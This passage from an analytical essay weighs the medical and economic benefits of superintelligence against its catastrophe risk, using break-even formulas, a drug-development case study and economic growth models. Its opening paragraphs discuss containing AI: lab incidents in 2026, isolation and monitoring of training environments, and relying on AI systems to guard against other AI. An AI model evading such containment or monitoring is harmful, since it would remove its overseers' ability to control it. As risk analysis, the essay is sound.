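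The objection to probabilities is partly right. The 20 and 5 per cent in the worked example are illustrations, not measurements. But we still have to choose a path, even if we refuse to estimate the risk. If a delay would destroy 5 per cent of the benefits, then anyone who prefers the uncontrolled path on the simple formula must believe that control would remove less than about five percentage points of risk. That belief is no better supported than the pessimists' numbers. The objection is much stronger against drastic measures. A rough guess is enough to justify better monitoring or a two-week pause, but it is a weak basis for halting a technology worldwide for decades.

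Slow adoption may not help inside AI laboratories, where the danger starts. Hospitals and banks take years to adopt new software, but an AI laboratory can immediately use its latest model to develop the next one. METR's finding that AI has helped sustain a faster pace of progress at Anthropic suggests this is already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that fast research does not by itself give AI power over the outside world, which is true as long as developers can contain what they build.

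The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence for both sides of the debate over containment. OpenAI isolated its training environments, cut back access and added monitoring, which is the ordinary engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it could then resume some of the work it had paused. But the failures happened at leading, well-funded companies that had strong reasons to avoid them. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. People would then rely on some AI systems to control others, and would need a way to know that the defending systems were trustworthy.

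Narayanan and Kapoor do not defend an uncontrolled path. They want societies to become better able to withstand AI failures, whatever the cause, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few developers because that would create single points of failure. In the formula's terms, they think u is lower than critics suppose and the wrong kind of control would raise c. Their confidence in ordinary safeguards is reasonable for systems worse at security than the engineers who guard them. Nobody has been able to test whether those safeguards would hold against a system far better at security than those engineers.

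## What the benefits are and which of them need superintelligence

How much we would lose by delaying superintelligence depends on which benefits require it. Less capable AI may deliver some benefits, and others may come slowly however capable the AI is.

### What supporters expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that "powerful AI" would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would meet the working definition of superintelligence. He thought it could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, cure most mental illness, and double lifespans to about 150 years.

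Amodei admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make this list. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but most of that gain came from preventing child deaths, and a second doubling would require slowing ageing. In November 2026, he still gave AI's great benefits as one reason not to halt development.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the stakes by the number of people who die, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year. He expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and therapies that restore the old to youthful health. His figure includes deaths from every cause, so better medicine could prevent at most that many. Existing medicine could already prevent some of them. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics usually cure it.

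In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30 per cent a year. At that rate, output would double in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

### How more intelligence could become better medicine

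Amodei bases his forecast on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei argues that because most such discoveries do not depend on one another, many brilliant researchers working in parallel could make them ten times as fast.

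The CRISPR example is less clear-cut than he suggests. Biologists could recognise CRISPR as an immune system only after they had sequenced enough viruses to match the fragments stored in bacteria. So they spent some of those 25 years collecting data that cleverer researchers would also have needed.

Amodei accepts that thinking alone cannot remove every limit. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data do not exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen thinks that human and institutional limits will slow progress more than Amodei expects.

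Another critic, in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks Amodei is too cautious and asks why AI would stay only a little smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years when it could help build something far smarter. Amodei answers that each further gain in intelligence brings less benefit. If he is right, most of the medical gains would come from AI not far above the best humans, and building something vastly more capable would add danger but little further medical benefit.

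### One drug from discovery to approval

Rentosertib, an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows where these limits are in practice. The disease scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis.

AI helped at the start. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine used a program called PandaOmics to search for a target, a molecule in the body for a drug to act on. The program combined data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. To check the method, the researchers trained it on data from before a certain date and tested whether it could predict the targets drug companies took up later. For fibrosis, its top candidate was TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a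 target for this lung disease.

A second program, Chemistry42, designed molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme. The first molecules bound well but dissolved poorly, and liver tissue broke them down too fast, so the team improved them. The work took about 18 months from target to drug candidate. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time at two and a half to four years, and the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts it at three to five.

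After that, the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", as reported by Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The later dates in this table are the company's hopes:

| Stage | What it involves | When | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | Programs propose, chemists make and test | End of 2019 to about mid-2021 | One to three and a half years |
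| Phase 1 | Safety tests, including a trial with 78 healthy volunteers | Early 2020s | Little or none |
| Phase 2a | 71 patients take the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks | Results published in 2025 | Little or none |
| Phase 3 | 320 patients take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks | September 2026 to December 2029 | Little or none |
| Application and review | Regulators examine the evidence | March to September 2030 | Little or none |

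On this schedule, the drug would take almost 11 years to go from target to approval, and the stage that AI shortened would account for about 14 per cent of that time. If a superintelligence had found the molecule in an afternoon and nothing else had changed, approval would come in spring 2029 instead of autumn 2030.

Biology explains only part of the remaining time. Phase 3 should last 39 months, although each patient takes the drug for only 12. Enrolment takes up 26 months, and adding hospitals could shorten it without any advance in AI.

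Amodei's best argument is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. Other things being equal, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against Covid in about nine months, because the vaccines worked so well and the need was urgent.

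It is too early to say whether rentosertib works that well. In the Phase 2a trial, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. But only 18 patients took that dose, according to AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, and only for 12 weeks.

AI could also reduce the share of drugs that fail. Ren and colleagues note that a badly chosen target is often discovered only in Phase 2, years after the choice. If AI doubled the share of drugs that succeed, patients would get twice as many new medicines even if every trial took as long as before. We can't tell from one promising drug whether AI is raising the success rate.

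### Would the economy explode?

Economic models of explosive growth rely on a loop. At present, an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. If AI could do every job, the economy could use its output to build AI workers too, and they would produce more output and more research. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A × K^β

where K is capital, which now includes the AI workers, and A is productivity. If β is 1, doubling the capital doubles output. If it is lower, each addition brings less. Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if

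λ/φ + β > 1

where λ/φ measures how much research effort raises productivity in the long run. An estimate for the United States is 0.32, meaning that 10 per cent more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 3 per cent. Any β above 0.68 is then enough for accelerating growth, so the loop can survive strongly diminishing returns.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth could happen without new ideas if AI workers were cheap. If the computing needed to match one human worker cost about $15,000, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 per cent a year. That price depends on a guess about how much computation the human brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used.

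Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect much slower growth because of "weak links". Most products require many different tasks, so the slowest tasks hold back the rest. If AI performs part of the economy's work with infinite productivity, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of costs that this work represented, and σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 1 per cent. Automating cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75, however, automating that cognitive work would more than triple output.

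The two papers also differ on what happens to the workers and machines that automation frees. Suppose AI takes over 90 per cent of the work and σ is 0.5. The formula above gives a tenfold rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold rise because they let all the freed workers and machines move into the remaining tenth of the work, which multiplies output by ten again. Part of the dispute is therefore about how quickly an accountant can become a nurse or an electrician. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that growth may never become explosive if such changes take long enough.

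Jones and Tonetti also project that growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth in their model exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in this faster scenario at 13 per cent in 2040 but expects at least 30 per cent by then, because automation could come sooner.

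A weakness of Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence is that it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how much work each industry had automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". Halving those estimates cuts machines' measured advantage over workers in annual productivity growth from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1.

History gives some support to their caution. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. But explosive growth requires a technology that can do every job, and none of those inventions could. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that growth can become ten times faster, as a singularity would require, only with full automation.

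Explosive growth therefore seems to depend more on how many kinds of task AI can do than on how well it does the hardest ones. AI that matched ordinary workers at every task, with robots for the physical ones, could produce such growth without being superintelligent. If a system were brilliant at mathematics but could not wire a house, the tasks it could not do would still limit growth.

### The benefits so far

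AI's results up to December 2026 fit the idea that bottlenecks limit progress. The largest gains have come in mathematics and software, where results are quick to check. Medicine has moved more slowly. Insilico Medicine has named 31 drug candidates, of which 13 have permission for human trials and one has reached Phase 3. Young drug programmes would have few candidates in late trials even without AI, but faster design will not help patients much until testing also speeds up.

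Gains in company profits are limited in a similar way. If a firm spends 5 per cent of its budget on programming, automating all of it can cut costs by at most 5 per cent, and the firm gains more than that only if cheaper software also gives it something new to sell. Economists disagree about the total effect of such savings. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, and another of 0.7 points.

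Bottlenecks may delay the benefits more than the dangers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a chain of tasks works only if every task succeeds, so an attacker has to disrupt just one. AI that is superhuman at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it makes most people richer. Some attacks also face bottlenecks, such as the laboratory still needed to make a biological weapon. But if Jones is right, the economic benefits of today's AI are a poor guide to how dangerous it already is.

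### Specialised and non-agentic AI

If the danger comes mainly from general systems that act on their own, developers could build other kinds of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for "tool AI" instead of superintelligence. The essay's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines tool AI as a combination of narrow systems and general ones of roughly average human ability, under guaranteed control. The drug rentosertib is a good example of what specialised AI can do. The two programs behind it were built for drug discovery, and people decided what to do with their results.

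In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues instead propose a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A researcher could ask which molecule was most likely to slow a disease, then decide whether to test it. A sufficiently capable Scientist AI would count as superintelligent under the working definition, which requires ability but not independence. Bengio's proposal could therefore be a controlled path to superintelligence, whereas Aguirre wants to stop short of it.

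One objection is that AI is useful because it is general. Amodei wants a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs laboratory work and invents new methods, not just a tool that analyses data. The history of CRISPR supports part of this, because the breakthrough came from connecting knowledge about bacteria with the problem of editing genes. But that is a stronger argument for broad knowledge, which a Scientist AI would also have, than for letting AI act by itself.

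Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) raises a more practical problem. It argues that agents will outcompete tools, because a human who must approve every step slows the system down. Agents can also learn faster, since they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. Turning a tool into an agent can be easy, because a simple program can repeatedly prompt a model for the next step and carry it out. Developers already run language models, which began as predictors of text, as agents.

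Branwen's point about speed matters much more in some fields than in others. In financial trading or cyber defence, waiting for human approval may mean losing. In drug development, a scientist who takes a week to approve a molecule adds almost nothing to a process that takes nearly 11 years. The point about learning is harder to answer, because much of what Amodei hopes for depends on choosing experiments well. Even if medicine doesn't need agents, companies have strong reasons to build them for software. Tool AI could probably deliver many medical benefits, but it would not stop anyone from building something more dangerous.

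Even so, these alternatives reduce the loss from delay. If a delay would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits that require superintelligence, but other AI can provide half of all the benefits in the meantime, the total loss is 10 per cent. In the earlier example, where control cuts the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, the largest acceptable loss was about 16 per cent. A 20 per cent loss would exceed that limit, so tool AI would be enough to make the controlled path the better choice.

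### Which benefits need more than present AI

Widening access to existing medicines depends more on money and working health services than on AI. Specialised AI systems can already help design new drugs. Preventing Alzheimer's disease or most cancers may take more than these systems, because researchers don't yet understand the causes well enough. METR's tests also suggest that current models are weak at deciding what is worth investigating. An AI with much better research judgment could help greatly, though it might not have to exceed humans at everything else.

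Reversing ageing is the benefit that most plausibly needs superintelligence. Ageing involves many interacting processes, and directly testing whether a treatment makes people live longer could take decades. Researchers would get few attempts, so choosing the right treatment early would be very valuable.

They would also need a faster way to tell whether a treatment works. Amodei thinks the most important requirement may be a reliable biomarker, a measure of how fast someone is ageing. Insilico Medicine already looks for drug targets with "ageing clocks" based on chemical marks on DNA and on proteins. Zhavoronkov hopes that TNIK will prove to be a longevity target, but the company acknowledges that its findings do not show that rentosertib is an anti-ageing therapy.

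A superintelligence might design a much better biological measure of ageing, but people would still need evidence that slowing ageing by that measure lengthens life. Ageing may be the problem that most needs superintelligence, but the need for this evidence could also make it one of the slowest to solve.

Some people might not have to wait for a complete solution to ageing, because a treatment that gave a 70-year-old ten more healthy years could keep that person alive until a better one arrived. Bostrom's case for haste assumes that rejuvenation would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years, but he accepts that an early breakthrough against ageing could justify a considerably longer wait for superintelligence. He thinks such a breakthrough could come from specialised AI or from research that does not use AI, but considers it more plausible if AGI is still decades away.

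## How much risk of catastrophe the benefits could justify

If superintelligence could give people alive today centuries of healthy life, some risk of catastrophe might be worth taking. The simplest way to ask how much is to compare only two options, building it now or never building it. The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which the two options are equally good, and building is better at any lower probability.

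### Building now or never

Bostrom calculates this figure from life expectancy alone. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half of the world's people are older than about 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at about 0.07 per cent a year, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone who always faced that risk would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

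Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone as soon as developers launch it. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

Bostrom also gives a general formula, which allows for changes in the quality of life. Building is better if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly risk of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q0 without superintelligence and q1 with it. If the quality stays the same, the formula gives 97 per cent again. If superintelligence raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the break-even risk would be 67 per cent.

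In this model x covers only death, so an outcome in which people survive but lose control of their future does not count as a catastrophe. For this reason, Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be even higher than 97 per cent. Anyone who thinks permanently losing control is nearly as bad as extinction would have to add the probability of that outcome to x.

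The break-even risk remains high even if the medical benefits are doubtful. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of leading to 1,400-year lives and otherwise changed nothing, life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. Assumptions about medical progress without superintelligence can matter more. If research without it had an even chance of bringing the same long lives in time for people alive today, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

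### What a distant year is worth

Nearly all of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, so the result depends heavily on how much people today value years they might live centuries from now. Economists often discount later benefits. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life 50 years away counts for less than a quarter as much as a year today, and one 200 years away counts for about a quarter of one per cent as much.

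In the formula, a 3 per cent discount rate works like an extra 3 per cent yearly risk of dying, so a life with yearly mortality m is worth 1/(0.03 + m) instead of 1/m. The life without superintelligence is worth 1/0.055, or about 18 of today's years, and the life with it 1/0.0307, or about 33. The break-even risk is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44 per cent. This calculation uses Bostrom's mortality rates and his medium discount rate, but it does not appear in his paper.

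Discounting also makes the length of the longer life almost irrelevant. At a 3 per cent discount rate, living forever would be worth 33.3 of today's years, so replacing 1,400 years with immortality would raise the break-even risk by only about one percentage point. With discounting, doubts about the medicine matter a great deal. At the same rate, if the chance of the long lives is one in ten, the break-even risk is about 7 per cent.

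People disagree about whether anyone should discount their own life in this way. The formula already includes the risk of dying before a given year, so the 3 per cent reflects only what Bostrom calls "pure time preference", or caring less about something simply because it comes later. That is hard to defend as a principle, since a year of good health will presumably feel as good in 2226 as it does now. But many people seem to choose as if distant years mattered less, and anyone modelling what benefits them has to decide whether to respect that.

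Even without discounting, people may value extra years less the more of them they have. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He models this by making the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. The break-even risk falls to 93 per cent without discounting and 35 per cent with it.

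Those figures probably still overstate how much risk people would take. Someone with this attitude to risk would refuse the coin flip, but would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. The estimates behind the 0.74 are also for lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds over a thousand years.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
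| 1,400 years of life | 97% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 93% |
| The same, with 3% discounting | 44% |
| The same, with both | 35% |
| One-in-ten chance of 1,400 years, with 3% discounting | 7% |
| 60 years of life | 33% |
| 60 years of life, with 3% discounting | 15% |

A more extreme form of diminishing returns is the idea that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. A 30-year-old who already expected to reach 70 would then gain almost nothing from living longer, and only a better quality of life could justify a significant risk. Bostrom rejects this idea. He suspects that long lives seem unattractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which rejuvenation would largely remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange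 for excellent health.

The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that any such formula captures what people want. He writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and would not answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. He offers no survey to support this, but his criticism identifies a real gap, because the calculation leaves out people's preferences about what happens to humanity after they die.

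### How much risk greater wealth could justify

Longer life is only one of the promised benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk faster economic growth would justify. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones admits that he made up the yearly risk to illustrate the trade-off.

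To compare money with lives, he starts from the values that American policymakers use, which imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1 per cent chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent that people gain from growth, so they should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the loss would equal 12 per cent of consumption, and they should stop at once.

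As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises from its starting point of six times consumption. At a 1 per cent yearly risk, people should stop when that value reaches ten times consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption comes to add less to well-being, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

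The answer depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a total risk of extinction of about 4 per cent.

Jones also considers a single risk, taken once when people adopt the technology. Without AI, consumption in this version grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The break-even risk depends on what AI brings:

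| What AI brings | γ about 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited wealth and half the mortality | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7 per cent. On the scale Jones uses, well-being today is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Ordinary growth would raise average well-being to 6.5, once the model discounts later years. Unlimited wealth would add only the remaining half point out of seven, which is worth risking everything for only if the risk is below one in fourteen.

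Longer lives raise the tolerable risk again because they do not run into this ceiling. Another million dollars adds little to a rich person's well-being, but another year of life adds a full year of it. In the model, halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At Jones's 1 per cent discount rate, the value of a life then rises by a third, from 1/0.02 to 1/0.015. That improvement alone would justify a 25 per cent risk, which accounts for most of the figures in the table's mortality rows.

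The value of γ matters less when the benefit is longer lives than when it is wealth. Jones notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1, and he finds values of 1 or below unappealing because they would make any risk short of certain extinction worth taking for unlimited wealth. If γ is 2 or more, even very fast growth could not clearly justify the 5 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey. Much longer lives could justify that risk, and even the survey's mean of 16 per cent. The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mainly on slowing or reversing ageing, the benefit whose arrival is hardest to predict.

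### What reducing the risk is worth

Someone who would accept a large risk still has good reason to pay to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's economic output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 per person.

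That is the value of removing the risk completely, which spending may not achieve. In his main example, Jones therefore assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. He also assumes that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output each year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

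Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The risk varied between 0 and 2 per cent, and the share of it that spending could remove varied from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output a year. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of runs, but zero in a third, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

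These averages depend on ranges that Jones chose, and no record of past results shows how much safety a billion dollars buys. The calculation does show that large spending can be justified without concern for future generations, because it counts only the interests of people alive today. When Jones also counted as many future people as are alive now, the best level of spending in his main example rose from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

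Bostrom's figures also imply that the people who expect most from superintelligence have the most to gain from making it safer. If success means 1,400 years of life, each percentage point of risk lowers the average person's life expectancy by 14 years, about a third of the years they would have left without superintelligence.

### Counting future people

Bostrom's break-even figure assumes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count, so extinction is much worse because it would prevent all of those lives.

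In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made the best-known argument for how much this matters. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could support 10^23 people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it would then prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

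Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would use up only a tiny part of the time available, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of that time.

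The same probabilities can justify opposite conclusions on the person-affecting and impersonal views. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by ten years would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive now, that reduction would prevent about 80 million deaths in expectation. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during the delay. If superintelligence could have saved most of them, the delay is unjustified on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, it is justified, because ten years is a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, while cutting the risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of that future in expectation, which is a million times as much.

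Bostrom's 2026 paper therefore does not contradict his earlier work, though it startled readers who knew him for warning about extinction. *Astronomical Waste* already said that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The newer paper works out that balance. Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it for future work that, he admits, "might never get done". In a reply to a reader, he describes the person-affecting view as possibly one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several moral theories.

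Bostrom notes that x in the model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Because the model gives no weight to future people, it then scores a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years the same as one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would surely call the first launch monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should usually prefer it to the second. One possible reply is that deliberately killing people is worse than allowing a dangerous technology to develop. That reply has some force, but it relies on a moral distinction that the life-expectancy model does not contain.

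Counting future generations changes the result, even without assuming that humanity will last billions of years or reach distant galaxies. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another 10,000 years at about its present size. Extinction would then destroy roughly 10,000 additional years of human life for each person alive today. If superintelligence lengthened only the lives of people alive now, the break-even risk would fall from 97 per cent to about 12 per cent.

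However, caring about future people does not always favour never building superintelligence, because they might benefit from it too, and a permanent ban would deprive all of them. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born every year and AI would double the length of every life. Someone who cared equally about all generations would then accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction for those longer lives.

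His main model shows the same split. With unlimited wealth and γ at 3, giving more weight to the future lowers the break-even risk from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent if AI does not make lives longer, but raises it from 27 to 91 per cent if AI halves mortality. Part of that increase arises because Jones leaves births unchanged when mortality falls, which means more people in every later generation. On the impersonal view, it is therefore much clearer whether to trade speed for safety than whether to build at all.

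### Can anyone predict effects so far away?

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, rejects the impersonal argument for delay. He points out that experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years. In his view, nobody can credibly claim to know what a policy will do over billions of years. He would therefore judge AI by its effects on people alive today and in the near future, which are easier to foresee. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

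Barnett also thinks that the argument in *Astronomical Waste* applies better to asteroids than to AI. A large enough asteroid could permanently end intelligent life on Earth. AI systems that killed humanity might build a civilisation of their own and spread through space, in which case the vast future would still happen, but without humans. And if humans are going to lose control eventually, delaying AI would postpone that loss by a period that is trivial on an astronomical scale.

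Charlie Guthmann, one of several readers who replied to the post, objected that Barnett cannot claim not to know AI's distant harms and then treat its medical benefits as guaranteed, particularly when drugs take so long to test. He also argued that some outcomes are easier to foresee than others. An observer five million years ago could not have predicted human history, but might have guessed that a much cleverer species would dominate chimpanzees.

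The long-term effect of extinction is easier to foresee, because if humanity dies out this century, it will still be gone in a million years. It is harder to predict whether surviving now would lead to a long and good future. Barnett's argument about AI successors depends on whether a civilisation of machines would be as valuable as a human one. If the machines felt nothing, or wanted nothing that people would recognise as worthwhile, replacing humanity with them could be almost as great a loss as an empty universe.

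Another reader, Denkenberger, argued that the stakes stay astronomical even if humans will almost certainly lose control in the end. If they have a 1 per cent chance of keeping it, and a future under human control would be better, then 1 per cent of an astronomically large value is still astronomically large. The arithmetic is correct, but the same reasoning would let a one-in-a-billion chance of improving the distant future outweigh the lives of everyone alive today. Few people accept such reasoning in other decisions, and Barnett is right to resist it here.

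Someone can reject it and still give weight to future people. The 10,000-year example gives them enough weight to lower the break-even risk to 12 per cent, and it requires no forecast about galaxies. Barnett's uncertainty is a good reason to distrust arguments that rest on the largest numbers, but a weaker reason to leave out the next few hundred generations.

### What a break-even figure leaves out

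Every break-even figure in this debate is based on a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Very few people propose never building it, and even the proposed worldwide halt is meant to be temporary. A gamble can be better than giving up superintelligence forever and still be worse than a safer way of getting there. The two-path inequality compares the gamble with that safer path.

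Bostrom accepts this. He calls the now-or-never model very simple, goes on to models in which developers can wait, and says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. Jones also leaves out safety research and delay, and notes that it may be best to hold AI back until the risk can fall no further. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model by adding the option to pause. Corrected results from 2025 show that under some assumptions the best choice is to pause before using the technology.

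Bostrom's life expectancies show how large the difference can be. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone. The average person could then expect 700 years of life, compared with 40 without it, so the gamble easily passes the 97 per cent test. Now suppose a slower path would cut the risk to 5 per cent, but a fifth of the people alive today would die before it was complete. Life expectancy on that path would be at least 0.8 × 0.95 × 1,400, or 1,064 years. The gamble would therefore give the average person 660 more years than never building superintelligence, but at least 364 fewer than the slower path.

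## How long it is worth waiting for more safety

In the last example, the slower path had a fixed length, but developers who can wait also have to decide when to stop waiting. Each year of safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe, but in that year some people whom superintelligence might have saved die of other causes. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The patient may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but could die before the operation.

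### A simple rule

Suppose that only people alive today count, and that all they want is to live to see a safe superintelligence. If a share m of them dies each year, a share exp(−mt) is still alive after t years. If launching superintelligence then carries a catastrophe probability p(t), the share of today's people who can expect to reach a good outcome is

exp(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Safety work makes p fall at a constant rate k. Waiting a little longer costs lives at the rate m. It also raises the chance of a good launch, 1 − p, at the proportional rate kp / (1 − p). As long as that gain is larger than m, it is worth waiting. The best moment to launch comes when the two are equal:

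kp / (1 − p) = m, which means p = m / (m + k)

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year (k is then about 0.105) and yearly mortality is Bostrom's 1/40, the best time to stop waiting is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. That takes about five months from a starting risk of 20 per cent, and about nine years from 50 per cent. If the risk is already below 19 per cent, waiting does more harm than good.

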